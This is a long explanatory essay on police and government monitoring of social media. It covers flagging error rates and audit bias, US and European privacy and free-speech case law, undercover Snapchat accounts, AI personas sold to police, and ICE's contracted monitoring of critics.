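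Comparing software with human officers makes most sense when the software replaces a decision that officers already make. No officer read Danny's posts before monitoring software, so there was no biased human reading for the software to replace.

### Audits and adjustments

A department can audit its software by comparing error rates by group and testing pairs of posts that differ only in dialect. It can then make the software fairer by setting separate cut-offs for each group and discounting incidents that its own patrols produced. To apply separate cut-offs, the department would have to know or guess each author's race, which many people would find objectionable in itself.

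An audit is only as good as its information about the people whom the software did not flag. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) derives how missing outcomes distort recall:

Measured recall = true recall × (real cases / recorded cases)

Suppose a neighborhood has 1,000 real threats and the software finds 400, so its recall is 40 percent. If police learn of only 100 of the other 600, their records contain 500 threats, and the measured recall is 80 percent. To estimate the true recall, auditors would have to read a random sample of posts that nobody had flagged.

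Unequal policing can also limit what any adjustment achieves. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, imagines a score that counts ten risk markers, such as past arrests. In both groups, 3 percent of people will commit a violent offense, and the score flags 62.4 percent of them. But among people who will not commit one, 35 percent in the heavily policed group have each marker, against 15 percent in the other group, because police have recorded more about them. As a result, 64 percent of the people flagged in the lightly policed group will commit a violent offense, against 11 percent in the heavily policed group. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it does not change how they rank people.

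The example is simplified, and the gap would be somewhat smaller if offenders in the heavily policed group also carried more markers. But it fits gang databases well, because a photograph with a neighbor or an address in public housing is easier to acquire in some neighborhoods than in others.

### Watching everyone equally

If unequal watching causes much of the problem, a department could watch everybody equally, which would remove one source of bias from the records. In the urn example, an officer who visited a randomly chosen neighborhood each day would eventually learn the true crime rates.

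Heavier monitoring can produce many more false alerts, even among equally harmless people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes two neighborhoods of 100,000 harmless people each. A system checks 100 facts about everyone and flags anyone who matches a suspicious pattern on at least three. In the lightly watched neighborhood, each fact has a 0.5 percent chance of matching by accident, and the system wrongly flags about 1,400 people. In the heavily watched one, the chance is 2 percent, and it wrongly flags about 32,300, or 23 times as many.

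Monitoring both neighborhoods heavily or both lightly would make them equal, but heavy monitoring would produce about 64,600 false alerts in total, compared with 2,800 for light monitoring. Light monitoring is fairer to harmless people in both places, though it would probably miss more real threats.

Equal monitoring also conflicts with the most effective way to raise precision, which is to start from credible tips. Tips aren't neutral, since neighbors may report some teenagers more readily than others. A reasonable compromise would be to act on tips and use a small random sample only to check the error rates. This would still mean reading the posts of people nobody suspects, and a sample of public posts would miss people who write only in closed groups.

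### Whether even accuracy is enough

A department could meet all three standards if base rates were equal. Even then, some critics would call the system unjust, based on objections that better measurement would not resolve.

The same mistake can do different amounts of harm. Semsar and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Michelle Alexander, note that people in white neighbourhoods often see police as a source of safety, while police presence in Black neighbourhoods can cause fear and escalate tension. Equalising the number of mistaken visits would therefore not equalise the harm.

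Accurate data may describe an unjust situation. In *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about an algorithm that forecasts crime there. The algorithm's developers had also used it to look for bias in policing. They found that when crime rose, arrests rose in wealthier neighborhoods and fell in poorer ones, and they recommended distributing patrols according to need. Some interviewees wanted to use the evidence to redistribute patrols in this way. Others took it as a reason to reject predictive policing and spend the money on repairing communities. They disagreed about what police are for, so a better audit would not have settled the matter. The developers' finding also complicates the critics' case, because a poor neighborhood can suffer from too little protection as well as too much suspicion.

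The simplest objection to the three standards is that they only compare groups. Software that wrongly flagged one in ten harmless teenagers in every group and neighborhood could satisfy all three.

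## Whether public posts deserve privacy

Some object to police software reading people's posts, even if it never made a mistake about anyone. Others reply that people who chose to post in public have nothing to complain about.

They argue that police may read public posts because police may read anything the public may read. This argument is good as far as it goes, since Danny could have limited his audience in a few seconds.

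Even if police may read any post that the public can read, monitoring vendors also copy posts, store them and link them to other posts. Justifying that requires a stronger premise, that police may do whatever a member of the public may do. This is doubtful, because police who keep a file on people's politics can send officers to their homes, and a neighbor with the same file can't.

### Reading one post and collecting them all

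Someone who posts five times a day will publish about 18,250 posts in ten years. At half a minute each, an officer would need 152 hours, or 19 working days, to read them, and no department would spend that long on a person it did not suspect of anything. The time needed used to protect people without any help from the law, but software removes that protection. The Brennan Center notes that the US Justice Department has advised police not to collect or use social media data indiscriminately, even when it is public.

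A collection can also reveal what no single post does. Suppose Danny's classmate Priya grows up and writes an anonymous account about living with depression, in a city of a million people. In separate posts she mentions that she works nights at a hospital, takes the number 9 bus and has a twin. Say that one resident in 100 works nights at a hospital, one in 50 takes that bus and one in 60 is a twin, and that these facts are unrelated:

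People who match = 1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/60 ≈ 3

The numbers in this example are invented, but the method is real. Three ordinary facts are nearly enough to identify her, and anyone reading her account can then learn about her depression. A determined ex-boyfriend could do the same, which is a concern in itself and hardly a reason for police to do it to everyone.

The change of audience is a weaker objection. Danny wrote for his teammates, and Priya for other people with depression. Police may misunderstand such posts, but that is a complaint about accuracy. If they understand Priya's post perfectly, she can object only that she did not write it for them, and anyone who posts publicly risks an unexpected reader. Her risk was small because most strangers do not care who she is, but a system that reads everybody's posts makes it nearly certain. The objection is therefore strong mainly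 against the collection of posts.

The same applies to deleted posts. Any reader could have taken a screenshot of Danny's joke before he deleted it, but few people save a stranger's jokes in case they matter later. If a vendor copies every post, the police can choose a suspect later and then read what he has tried to delete.

### What American courts count as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police who search for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant from a judge. If what they do does not count as a "search", the amendment does not restrict it. To decide what counts as a search, courts since *Katz v. United States* (1967) have asked whether a person tried to keep something private and whether society regards that person's expectation of privacy as reasonable. A public post seems to fail both tests.

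The rule on information given to third parties further weakens Danny's claim to privacy. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records or in the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give that information to a company. Danny gives his post to a company and also makes it public.

The Court began to limit this reasoning when police started tracking people electronically. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records from his wireless carrier without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, although the carrier held them and the suspect had spent much of that time in public. It described such data as "detailed, encyclopedic, and effortlessly compiled", according to the UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United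 States*. Police could use the data to trace anybody's past movements without having decided in advance whom to follow.

The objection to collecting posts resembles what lawyers call the mosaic theory, under which a court judges a series of police actions as a whole, even if no single action is a search. Kerr, in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, points out that courts had previously judged each step of an investigation separately, and argues that they should continue to do so. A mosaic rule requires judges to decide how much monitoring amounts to a search. Dorf on Law's *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020) accepts Kerr's case against the strong form of the theory but would still have courts weigh the amount of data collected. It argues that this has caused few problems beyond the line-drawing that occurs in nearly every area of law.

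The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) changed this dispute. Someone robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and police had no suspect. They obtained a warrant requiring Google to search its location records for phones within 150 meters of the credit union, and eventually got three names and about two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 meters, roughly every two minutes. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search.

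The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It noted that a limit in hours would raise many questions, such as how often the limit resets and whether two agencies get twice as much time. Even short tracking can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. And a small extract does little to limit police power when officers can choose it, with hindsight, from a database that covers everything. Justice Alito, dissenting, stressed that the tracking was brief, that it covered a public place and that Chatrie had turned on Google's location service himself.

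So the difficulty of drawing a line, which was a reason to reject the mosaic theory, became a reason to protect location data however short the period it covers. Courts can't solve the problem that way for public posts, because requiring a warrant to read one tweet would be absurd. If police ever need a warrant for a large collection of posts, a judge will have to decide how large.

The other obstacle is more serious. When the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party rule, it reasoned that phone users do not truly share their location, in the normal sense of wanting somebody to see it. Danny did want people to see his post. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), treats it as unsettled when information is truly shared, but it is hard to think of a clearer case than a public post. Danny's best argument would be that he shared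 each post, but not the searchable ten-year record that a vendor made of them.

For now, American police almost certainly need no warrant to read public posts, and no Supreme Court decision requires one to collect them in bulk. The argument that public posts deserve privacy might succeed one day.

### Buying data instead of asking a judge

Police can also buy information. They do not need a warrant for public posts, so buying the posts does not avoid one. But vendors and data brokers also sell phone location records, and since *Chatrie* police have needed a warrant, except in emergencies, to demand such records from the company that holds them.

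*Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) describes how agencies from the Department of Homeland Security to local police departments buy location and other data to track people over time. Some officials have concluded that the Fourth Amendment governs these purchases, but most have decided that buying the data is a valid way to bypass it.

Agencies that buy location data reason that anyone may buy it, so police may too. This argument has some force, because the cases so far concerned records that police had compelled a company to produce, not records a company sold willingly. But the harm to the person tracked is the same either way, and the company's willingness to sell is not that person's consent. Someone who did not truly share their movements with the first company did not share them with a broker either. According to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*, courts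 have still not squarely decided whether buying such data is constitutionally the same as demanding it. Until they do, an agency that lacks probable cause may be able to buy the data instead. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (2026) says that the immigration agency ICE already buys phone location data.

Posts and location data are easy to combine. An analyst can see from Danny's post that he may be angry with Northgate, and might learn from a broker's records whether his phone has been there.

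### Police officers as online friends

The argument that public posts deserve no privacy does not apply to posts that only friends can see. Police often gain access to these posts by becoming friends with the user on the platform, and Massachusetts has the most developed law on this practice.

In April 2017 a Boston officer sent a Snapchat friend request to a private account called "Frio Fresh", using a made-up name and the app's default picture. The owner, Averyk Carrasquillo, accepted. In May the officer saw a short video of someone, visible from the chest down, with what looked like a revolver. Half an hour later he saw another video, which showed Carrasquillo in a gym the officer recognized. Police found Carrasquillo nearby in the same clothes, with a revolver in his pocket that his criminal record barred him from carrying.

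In *Commonwealth v. Carrasquillo* (2022), the defendant argued that a private account always carries an expectation of privacy. Prosecutors argued that posting anything always destroys it, which is the view of most American courts that have considered the question. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected both rules and weighed the circumstances. Carrasquillo's account was private and his videos vanished within a day, which the judges compared to a letter in disappearing ink. But he had about 100 friends, was unsure of his own settings, and had accepted a police officer he didn't know without checking who it was. The court held that the officer had not conducted a search.

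Two footnotes in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's opinion may matter more in later cases than the result. The court wrote that the answer might be different if an officer posed as a close friend or relative. It also distinguished what Carrasquillo chose to show from metadata, the hidden information attached to a video. Metadata can include the sender's location and phone number, and a vendor's copy of a post may contain both.

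Defendants have since had more success by arguing discrimination. Richard Dilworth accepted a friend request from the Boston gang unit in 2017 and posted videos of himself with what looked like a gun. Police arrested him with a loaded pistol in January 2018 and with another in May, while he was on bail. His lawyer surveyed defense attorneys and found 20 Snapchat cases, in which 17 defendants were Black and three were Hispanic. A judge ordered the police to disclose the names and cartoon portraits on their fake accounts, which might show whom they were trying to attract. The police refused, saying disclosure would endanger informants and end one of their most effective techniques against gun violence. A detective said the technique had led to the recovery of hundreds of firearms.

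In *Commonwealth vs. Richard Dilworth* (2024), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld a trial court's dismissal of the charges against Dilworth. It ruled that someone can challenge racially selective monitoring without first showing that police invaded his privacy. The dismissal had a serious consequence, because police had twice found Dilworth with a loaded gun and he avoided trial for it. But the trial judge had been open to redaction, a private review or a protective order, and the police offered none of them.

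The court went further a year later. In Lowell, a detective had created a Snapchat account with a "nonwhite" name and portrait and sent requests to accounts that already followed his colleagues' fake profiles. He tried to collect as many friends as possible, not only people he suspected. When he saw signs of a crime, he saved the video in a private library. One video showed somebody firing a gun from a car, which led police to Nathaniel Rodriguez and the gun. The department had no policy on social media monitoring. Of the people charged through this monitoring, all five whose race was known were nonwhite, in a city that was about half white.

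In *Commonwealth vs. Nathaniel Rodriguez* (2025), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court found this enough to infer selective enforcement and sent the case back so that prosecutors could offer a race-neutral reason. Prosecutors had argued that the detective could not have discriminated because he did not know the race of the account's owner. The court answered that police can target a group partly defined by race without knowing each member's race. That seems right, though five people are a very small sample.

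### Boston's aliases and accounts run by AI

These rulings have led to few rules inside the Boston police. The Brennan Center (2026) obtained more than 1,000 pages of the department's documents through a records request filed in January 2020. Analysts at the city's intelligence center use online aliases mostly to watch, but they may also befriend or message people without saying that they work for the police. The intelligence center does not require analysts to document their ongoing use of an alias, and it keeps no central audit trail. The gang unit monitors minors, and officers are told to watch gang members' relatives and "associates" who are not suspected of anything. The department began drafting a policy in February 2022 and had not finished it by May 2026.

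Under such a system, a police officer could befriend Danny online because his cousin Marcus is on a list. There may be no record of how long the officer watched him.

Software can keep up far more false friendships than an officer can. In April 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a New York company, Massive Blue, was selling police a product called Overwatch, which runs AI-generated personas that talk to people by text message and on social media. Its intended targets included human traffickers and "college protesters". Pinal County, Arizona, had a $360,000 contract, and 404 Media knew of no resulting arrests by the summer of 2024.

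Ordinary undercover work is legally justified on the ground that anyone who confides in another person takes the risk that he is an informer. Courts accept this partly because rejecting it would mean forbidding undercover work altogether, which would protect many criminals. The risk was also limited, because police had to pay an officer and would normally choose a target worth the expense. If one program can befriend every student at Danny's school, that limit disappears, and the same rule permits much wider surveillance. The Massachusetts cases all concerned accounts run by officers, so they do not settle whether the rule should cover such a program.

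An AI persona can also imitate someone the target knows by learning from that person's posts. The Massachusetts court's footnote about posing as a close friend would then matter a great deal. A persona can influence what the target says, too. If a new "classmate" asks Danny whether he is serious about Friday and he answers with a worse joke, the police have helped create the evidence against him. Investigators of child abuse or trafficking may have good reasons to use such personas on sites where offenders look for victims, but the case for using them on teenagers in general is very weak.

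### Private life in public under European law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with them only under a law, for a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and no more than is necessary in a democratic society. Since *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights has treated even public information as part of private life when authorities systematically collect and store it. A court can therefore find that police interfered with someone's privacy by systematically collecting their public posts and still rule that the interference was justified.

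In *Catt v. United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that police had violated a protester's right to respect for private life, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, by keeping records about him. John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties with no criminal convictions, had attended protests against an arms factory in Brighton, some of which turned violent. Police recorded his attendance in a database on "domestic extremism". The court accepted that they had good reason to collect information on the protests, but found that they should not have kept his because it revealed his political opinions and the rules set no clear maximum period for storing it.

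In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a protester's privacy and freedom of expression. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police who were monitoring the internet found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel. They apparently used facial recognition to identify him and later to locate him in the metro, where they arrested him. He was fined for failing to notify the authorities of his one-man demonstration. The court objected above all to the use of such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester, so the ruling does not bar police from reading public Telegram channels. It had little practical benefit for Glukhin, because Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights the year before.

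In Britain, under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, covert monitoring counts as "directed surveillance" when it is part of a specific investigation and is likely to yield private information about someone. The Home Office's code of practice applies this definition to the internet. An officer who looks up a name to see whether a person has a profile is unlikely to need authorization, but she should consider getting it if she decides to monitor the profile or extract information from it for her records. Under the code, people may keep some expectation of privacy in openly available posts because they did not publish them for covert investigation.

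This matches the difference between glancing and collecting quite well, but it has two gaps. A senior police officer, rather than a judge, gives the authorization. And under the code, general monitoring of the internet for trends or signs of crime, outside any specific investigation, needs no authorization. The software could therefore scan everybody in Danny's town, and the rules would apply only once an officer took an interest in him.

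### Four cases, from one post to ten years

Danny posted his two sentences about Northgate on a public account, so his is the easiest case for the simple argument that public posts aren't private. Under American law, reading the post is not a search, and a British officer could read it without authorization. Danny may fairly complain that the police misread him, or that they kept the post after the game, but not that they saw it.

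Suppose instead that Danny had posted the same words for 100 friends only. If one of them showed the post to the police, he would have little reason to complain, because friends may report threats. If police demanded it from the platform, he would have a much stronger complaint, since the Supreme Court has said that people reasonably regard emails and photographs on a company's servers as their own. If an officer had friended him under a false name, his claim in Massachusetts would depend on how careful he had been. That test is hard on a seventeen-year-old, who will probably accept anyone who seems to go to his school. Danny still has some claim to privacy, but a modest one, because he shared the post with 100 people.

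Someone who writes in a group chat of six teammates has a much stronger claim to privacy than someone who posts publicly, because the chat is close to a conversation in a locker room. *Commonwealth vs. Anthony Flores* (Goldenberg, 2026) sets out the strict conditions police must meet to intercept such messages in Massachusetts. A senior prosecutor, or an assistant with special authority, must apply to a judge and show probable cause, a link to organized crime, and that ordinary methods have failed or probably would. But an officer whom a teammate unwittingly added to the chat might read the same messages without meeting any of these conditions. Group size also matters, and a chat with 5,000 members and an open invitation link is effectively public, whatever the app calls it.

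In the last case, Danny is now 27, and a vendor sells his local police every public post he has written since he was 17, including the ones he deleted. He chose to publish each post, and a court that judged them separately would find nothing to protect. But together they may show when he lost his faith, whom he loved, what he was treated for and how he voted. An officer with no particular reason to ask can have a language model summarize them in a minute.

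Under the European approach, police would have to justify keeping such a record, and after *Catt* they would struggle to do so for a man they suspect of nothing. American law probably permits it. Yet the ten-year archive has a stronger claim to protection than the joke Danny shared with 100 friends, even though everything in the archive was once public. A rule based only on his privacy settings would protect the joke but not the archive.

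## Monitoring and the freedom to speak

Privacy law mostly concerns how police obtain a post. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, restricts what officials may do to people because of what they said, no matter how the officials came to read it.

Police can punish the author of a post for making a threat, investigate whether the author means it, or watch lawful posts for signs that somebody will commit a crime later. The law restricts punishment the most and watching the least, although watching affects far more people.

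### When a threat is a crime

The First Amendment does not protect a "true threat", which is a serious statement that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. Political exaggeration is not a true threat, and in 1969 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a young man who had told a rally that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, he wanted President Johnson in his sights first.

The Court tightened the rule in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Over about two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept opening new accounts. One message told her to die. She stopped walking alone and canceled some of her performances. Colorado convicted him without having to prove he was aware that his messages could be taken as threats. The Court held that prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that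 the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence.

The Court based its reasoning on the chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech or association because they fear being watched or punished. Someone who could go to prison for a misunderstood remark will also keep quiet about things he has every right to say. The Court accepted that preventing this would leave some frightening messages unpunished.

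To convict Danny, a prosecutor would need evidence that he realized some readers might take his two sentences about Northgate literally. His account was public, which helps the prosecutor. But he had just posted the game schedule, which suggests he expected everyone to understand that he meant the game. Even a classifier that recognized threatening words perfectly would not identify a crime, because the crime also depends on what the author was thinking.

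### When police may ask questions

Police need much less to investigate a post than the state needs to punish its author, and an officer who calls Danny's school about his post is not punishing him. If police had to prove that a post was a true threat before making a phone call, they could not find out whether it was one.

The First Amendment forbids officials to retaliate against someone for lawful speech in ways that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again. But a police visit to check whether a threat is real looks the same to the person visited as one meant to silence a critic. The difference is the officers' reason for coming, and most of the evidence of that reason is in their own files.

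### Why it is hard to sue over being watched

People whom police only watch have trouble getting a court to hear their claims. A federal court will decide a case only if the person suing has "standing", which is roughly a concrete injury that the court could remedy.

In the late 1960s the US Army collected information on civilian political activity, partly by sending agents to public meetings, and stored it in a computer file. Activists sued, arguing that the program discouraged people from speaking. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. The majority held that the activists could not sue merely because the program's existence deterred them, and that they had to show a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one.

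The Court was equally strict in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had paid to travel abroad so they could talk to contacts without the government intercepting their conversations. The majority held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come.

Under these decisions, Danny would have to show that police were watching him in particular to sue, and police have no duty to tell him. Two federal appeals courts have allowed suits by people whose claims rested on more than fear. One let churches in Arizona sue over undercover agents at their services because members had stopped attending, which was a measurable loss. The other let Muslims in New Jersey sue the New York police in 2015, on the ground that singling people out by religion is itself an injury.

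### What ICE asked its contractors to watch

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration agency, runs a programme to find threats against itself, and the programme involves all three uses of speech. In December 2026 the Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley published an investigation of it, *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'*.

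ICE's plan to monitor social media began before the current administration. Baio's *ICE plans to monitor social media for threats and negative comments* reports that the agency asked companies in November, apparently November 2024, whether they could do such work. ICE explained in the request that threats against its leaders, staff and buildings had increased over two years, many of them online, and had led to physical attacks on facilities and employees' homes. The agency seems to have reused old text, because the list of sites to search included Vine, a video app that closed in 2017.

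Besides a list of threats, ICE asked for real-time monitoring with automatic alerts and for reports on whether posts were positive, neutral or negative. Contractors were to look for a "proclivity for violence" in people who made threats. The signs included posts showing weapons and "empathy or affiliation" with a group that had violent tendencies. ICE also wanted psychological profiles, the contents of deleted messages, facial recognition and precise locations. Contractors had to report daily, even when there was nothing to report, and their statistics could include the total number of negative references to ICE.

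That request also limited contractors to public content when they searched social media, though they could use proprietary sources for other information. They could not contact the people they watched, get around access restrictions or impersonate a real person. These rules would have barred contractors from befriending anyone under a false name, as the Boston and Lowell officers did on Snapchat.

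The instructions of May 2025 kept most of this. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) lists nine platforms that ICE named: Facebook, X, Instagram, Flickr, Snapchat, Bluesky, LinkedIn, Reddit and Pinterest. Contractors were to summarize negative references to the agency every day and again sort posts by their attitude toward it. They were also to track changes in a user's mood, topics and posting frequency, for months if necessary. Maxwell (2026) reports in *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* that they could again search for deleted posts and write psychological profiles.

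ICE hired Amivero, a Virginia company, on September 22, 2025, under an order worth up to $8.19 million over three years. Contract data show an average of 15 full-time staff on the order. ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility runs the work. Critics object that this office exists to investigate misconduct by ICE's own employees. Much of its work is of that kind, but ICE also lists threat management among the duties of the office's security program.

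ICE does not directly notify people whose posts it collects. According to YAC News, the agency's August 2025 privacy assessment lists two ways to avoid collection, which are to stop posting or to restrict who can see the posts. Either would keep someone from criticizing the agency publicly on social media.

### Finding threats by counting criticism

ICE has reason to look for threats. In September 2025 a gunman fired at its Dallas field office and killed two detainees. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, says death threats against officers have risen by 8,000 percent since Donald Trump returned to office. That means 81 times as many threats, but the scale of the problem depends on how many there were before, and the department withheld the yearly count when reporters asked for it.

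Even if the increase is enormous, sorting posts by opinion is a poor way to find threats. Suppose people write a million posts about ICE in a day, of which 600,000 are negative and 60 are real threats, all of them negative. These numbers are invented. Keeping only the negative posts would find every threat, but:

Precision of "negative" as a sign of a threat = 60 / 600,000 = 0.01 percent

The negative label barely helps the analyst find threats, because it would still leave 600,000 posts to read. A search for statements about hurting someone would discard nearly all of them. ICE evidently knows this, because its privacy assessment describes searches built on "threat-based keywords".

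Tracking anger at ICE online might still help with forecasting. If that anger rises before attacks on ICE buildings, the agency could use a daily count of angry posts to decide when to add guards, much as the Capitol Police should have heeded the posts before January 6. But the agency could get that count without names, profiles or a record of any one user's moods.

Little is known about how many threats the monitoring has found. An ICE official told a court that the office investigated 131 cases of threats and "doxing", or publishing someone's private details, between January 2025 and March 2026. WIRED, excerpted in beSpacific's *ICE’s Internal Watchdog Is Now Investigating Online Critics*, found only one prosecution in which the office was credited. A California man pleaded guilty in that case, which concerned the harassment of an ICE lawyer and her mother. The harassment began before Trump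 returned to office. The reporters may have missed other prosecutions, and a warning or an extra guard can prevent harm without one. Still, if death threats have risen by 8,000 percent, as the department says, its monitoring could be expected to have led to more convictions.

DHS denies conducting mass surveillance and says it uses technology to investigate crime while respecting civil liberties. Mary Ellen Callahan, the department's chief privacy officer under an earlier administration, said that threats against officers could not justify collecting personal information wholesale.

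### A warning at a polling station

On January 8, 2026, Paigelynn Gonyea, who makes online content in New York State, published an Instagram post naming and condemning Jonathan Ross, the ICE agent who had shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis the day before. On June 23, two ICE agents found Gonyea working at a polling station in Syracuse. They gave her a written notice that she might be breaking federal law and asked her to sign it and take down the post. She refused, according to Focal News' *ICE Plans Real-Time Social Media Surveillance, Berkeley Investigation Reveals* (2026).

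A DHS spokesperson later said that Gonyea had posted Ross's home address, which she denies. The department has not charged her, and she has requested the evidence under the Freedom of Information Act. Even if she did post the address, that alone would not settle the case, because federal law makes it a crime to publish an officer's home address in order to threaten or intimidate him, or knowing that someone else will use it that way. Naming an officer and condemning what he did is ordinary criticism.

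Mannion (2026), the local congressman, wrote to DHS that the notice contained errors, lacked specifics and had no agent's signature. He asked how many Americans had received such a notice and what refusing to sign would mean. It isn't clear whether the monitoring contractors had found Gonyea's post, but a contractor following ICE's instructions would have counted it as a negative reference. Agents acted on the post more than five months after she wrote it. That delay is strange if anyone thought the post put Ross in danger.

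The same agents had gone to David Streever's house in Rochester that day. He had sent ICE's acting director an email comparing him to a Nazi official and predicting that his conscience would torment him. Streever was in Europe, so they left a similar notice with his wife. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices* that agents then tracked his return flight and looked for him at a New York airport and a hotel. The agency had no information on him when the email arrived, and an ICE official told the court that the office decided to investigate for that reason.

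Streever's case shows how the government defends the visits, though it does not test social media monitoring because he did not post anything. He sued, saying that the agents' actions had made him censor himself. Government lawyers called in-person visits with warnings "a critical tool" against rising threats and said the visits do not violate the First Amendment. They did not argue that his email was a threat they could prosecute.

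Police sometimes have to visit people who turn out to be harmless. But an agent who suspects a threat needs to find out whether the speaker means it, and a form telling the speaker to stop helps only to end the speech. If officials may deliver such a form without claiming that the speech was a threat, they can still visit critics whom the rule in *Counterman* protects from prison.

### Unmasking anonymous accounts

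Gonyea and Streever used their own names. To find people who do not, DHS has sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas, which are demands for records that need no judge's approval. *Streever v. Mullin* (2026), Streever's complaint, describes a man who emailed an ICE lawyer asking him not to gamble with an asylum seeker's life. Five hours later Google told the man that DHS had demanded his account details, and about two weeks later agents came to his home. When he challenged the subpoena, DHS withdrew it. According to his lawyers, DHS has repeatedly withdrawn subpoenas when challenged, so that courts never rule on the practice. EFF, a digital rights group, has sued for records of these subpoenas.

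The government has since turned to grand juries, which investigate in secret and whose subpoenas are harder to fight. On November 16, 2026, four anonymous users of Bluesky, X and Instagram filed a class action, *Bluesky Poster 1 v. Pirro*. The ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics* (2026) describes at least 35 subpoenas in what prosecutors call Investigation 18. The users argue that the government began the investigation in bad faith to identify and punish dissenters, in breach of the First and Fourth Amendments, and they want a court to stop it. DHS calls the accusation false and says that ICE investigates all credible threats (Robinson, *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury*, 2026).

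The suit challenges the subpoenas but not the monitoring contract, so winning would leave the monitoring as it is. *Laird* helps explain why the suit leaves out the contract. A user whose name prosecutors have demanded can point to a subpoena, but a user whose post went into a daily count of criticism probably can't prove it. The subpoenas are also the better target because they remove the anonymity that some people need to speak at all.

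### Reading the posts of foreign students

Noncitizens have more to lose, because the government can revoke a visa without a criminal conviction. In March 2025 the State Department was reportedly using AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. Since June 2025 it has also told student visa applicants to make their accounts public.

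Detecting support for a banned organization is harder for an AI model than detecting threats. Such support is an opinion, and so is criticism of Israel's war in Gaza, so the model has to distinguish one opinion from another. A student who posts "Free Palestine" may hold almost any view of Hamas. The base rate of posts that express support is also unknown, because no one has defined which posts count.

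Academic groups sued over the arrests and visa cancellations that followed. At the trial in Boston in July 2025, an official testified that analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 people, most of whose names came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hatred of Israel and Jews. The analysts wrote reports on 100 to 200 of them. A private group with a political aim therefore made at least part of the selection, and any software used on the list would have reflected its choices.

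In September 2025 the judge, William Young, ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by singling out noncitizens for their political speech, and that people lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens. That decision concerned arrests and deportations. Three labor unions challenged the monitoring itself in a case they filed in New York that October. They argue that it has led members to delete posts and withdraw from union activity online. The argument is a careful attempt to meet *Laird*, since the loss of active members is a harm the unions can show a court, as the Arizona churches could.

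The Brennan Center points out that people seeking a visa to the United States may avoid controversial subjects, and so may the Americans who write to them. For example, a student's cousin in Ohio could reasonably decide not to tag them in a photograph from a protest.

### Hashtags, protests and the Postal Service

Police were searching social media for political keywords well before the current disputes. Between 2014 and 2016, Boston police used the vendor Geofeedia to search for terms including #MuslimLivesMatter and "ummah", an Arabic word for the worldwide community of Muslims. The ACLU of Massachusetts obtained the records, published them in 2018, and found that the department had classed such words as Islamist extremist terminology.

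Boston had reason to worry about terrorism after two brothers bombed its marathon in 2013, but searching for terms like #MuslimLivesMatter and "ummah" was a useless way to detect it. #MuslimLivesMatter spread after a man murdered three Muslim students in North Carolina in February 2015, so the search would have collected posts from people mourning them. The errors also fell on one religion by design, because "ummah" flags almost only Muslims, whereas a keyword like "murder" flags careless speakers of every faith.

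In 2015, the vendor ZeroFox labeled organizers of peaceful Black Lives Matter protests in Baltimore as threat actors. Direct Message News' *In 2015, ZeroFox flagged peaceful Black Lives Matter organisers as threat actors* (2026) reports that ICE gave the company $15 million in July 2026 to watch for doxing. According to the Brennan Center, ICE also used social media to follow the campaigns of Migrant Justice, a farm workers' group in Vermont, so it could find members to arrest and keep files on the people they knew.

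Conservatives have been targets too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) describes how the US Postal Service used AI tools in March 2021 to follow right-leaning accounts on Parler and Telegram that discussed protests against lockdowns and 5G phone masts. The Postal Service has its own police, the Postal Inspection Service, to protect mail and postal workers. In 2022 its inspector general concluded that some of the searches had exceeded that authority because search terms such as "protest" had no connection to the mail.

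People tend to accept monitoring of movements they dislike, but the Postal Service case is a reason not to, because the agency's next leader can change the keyword list.

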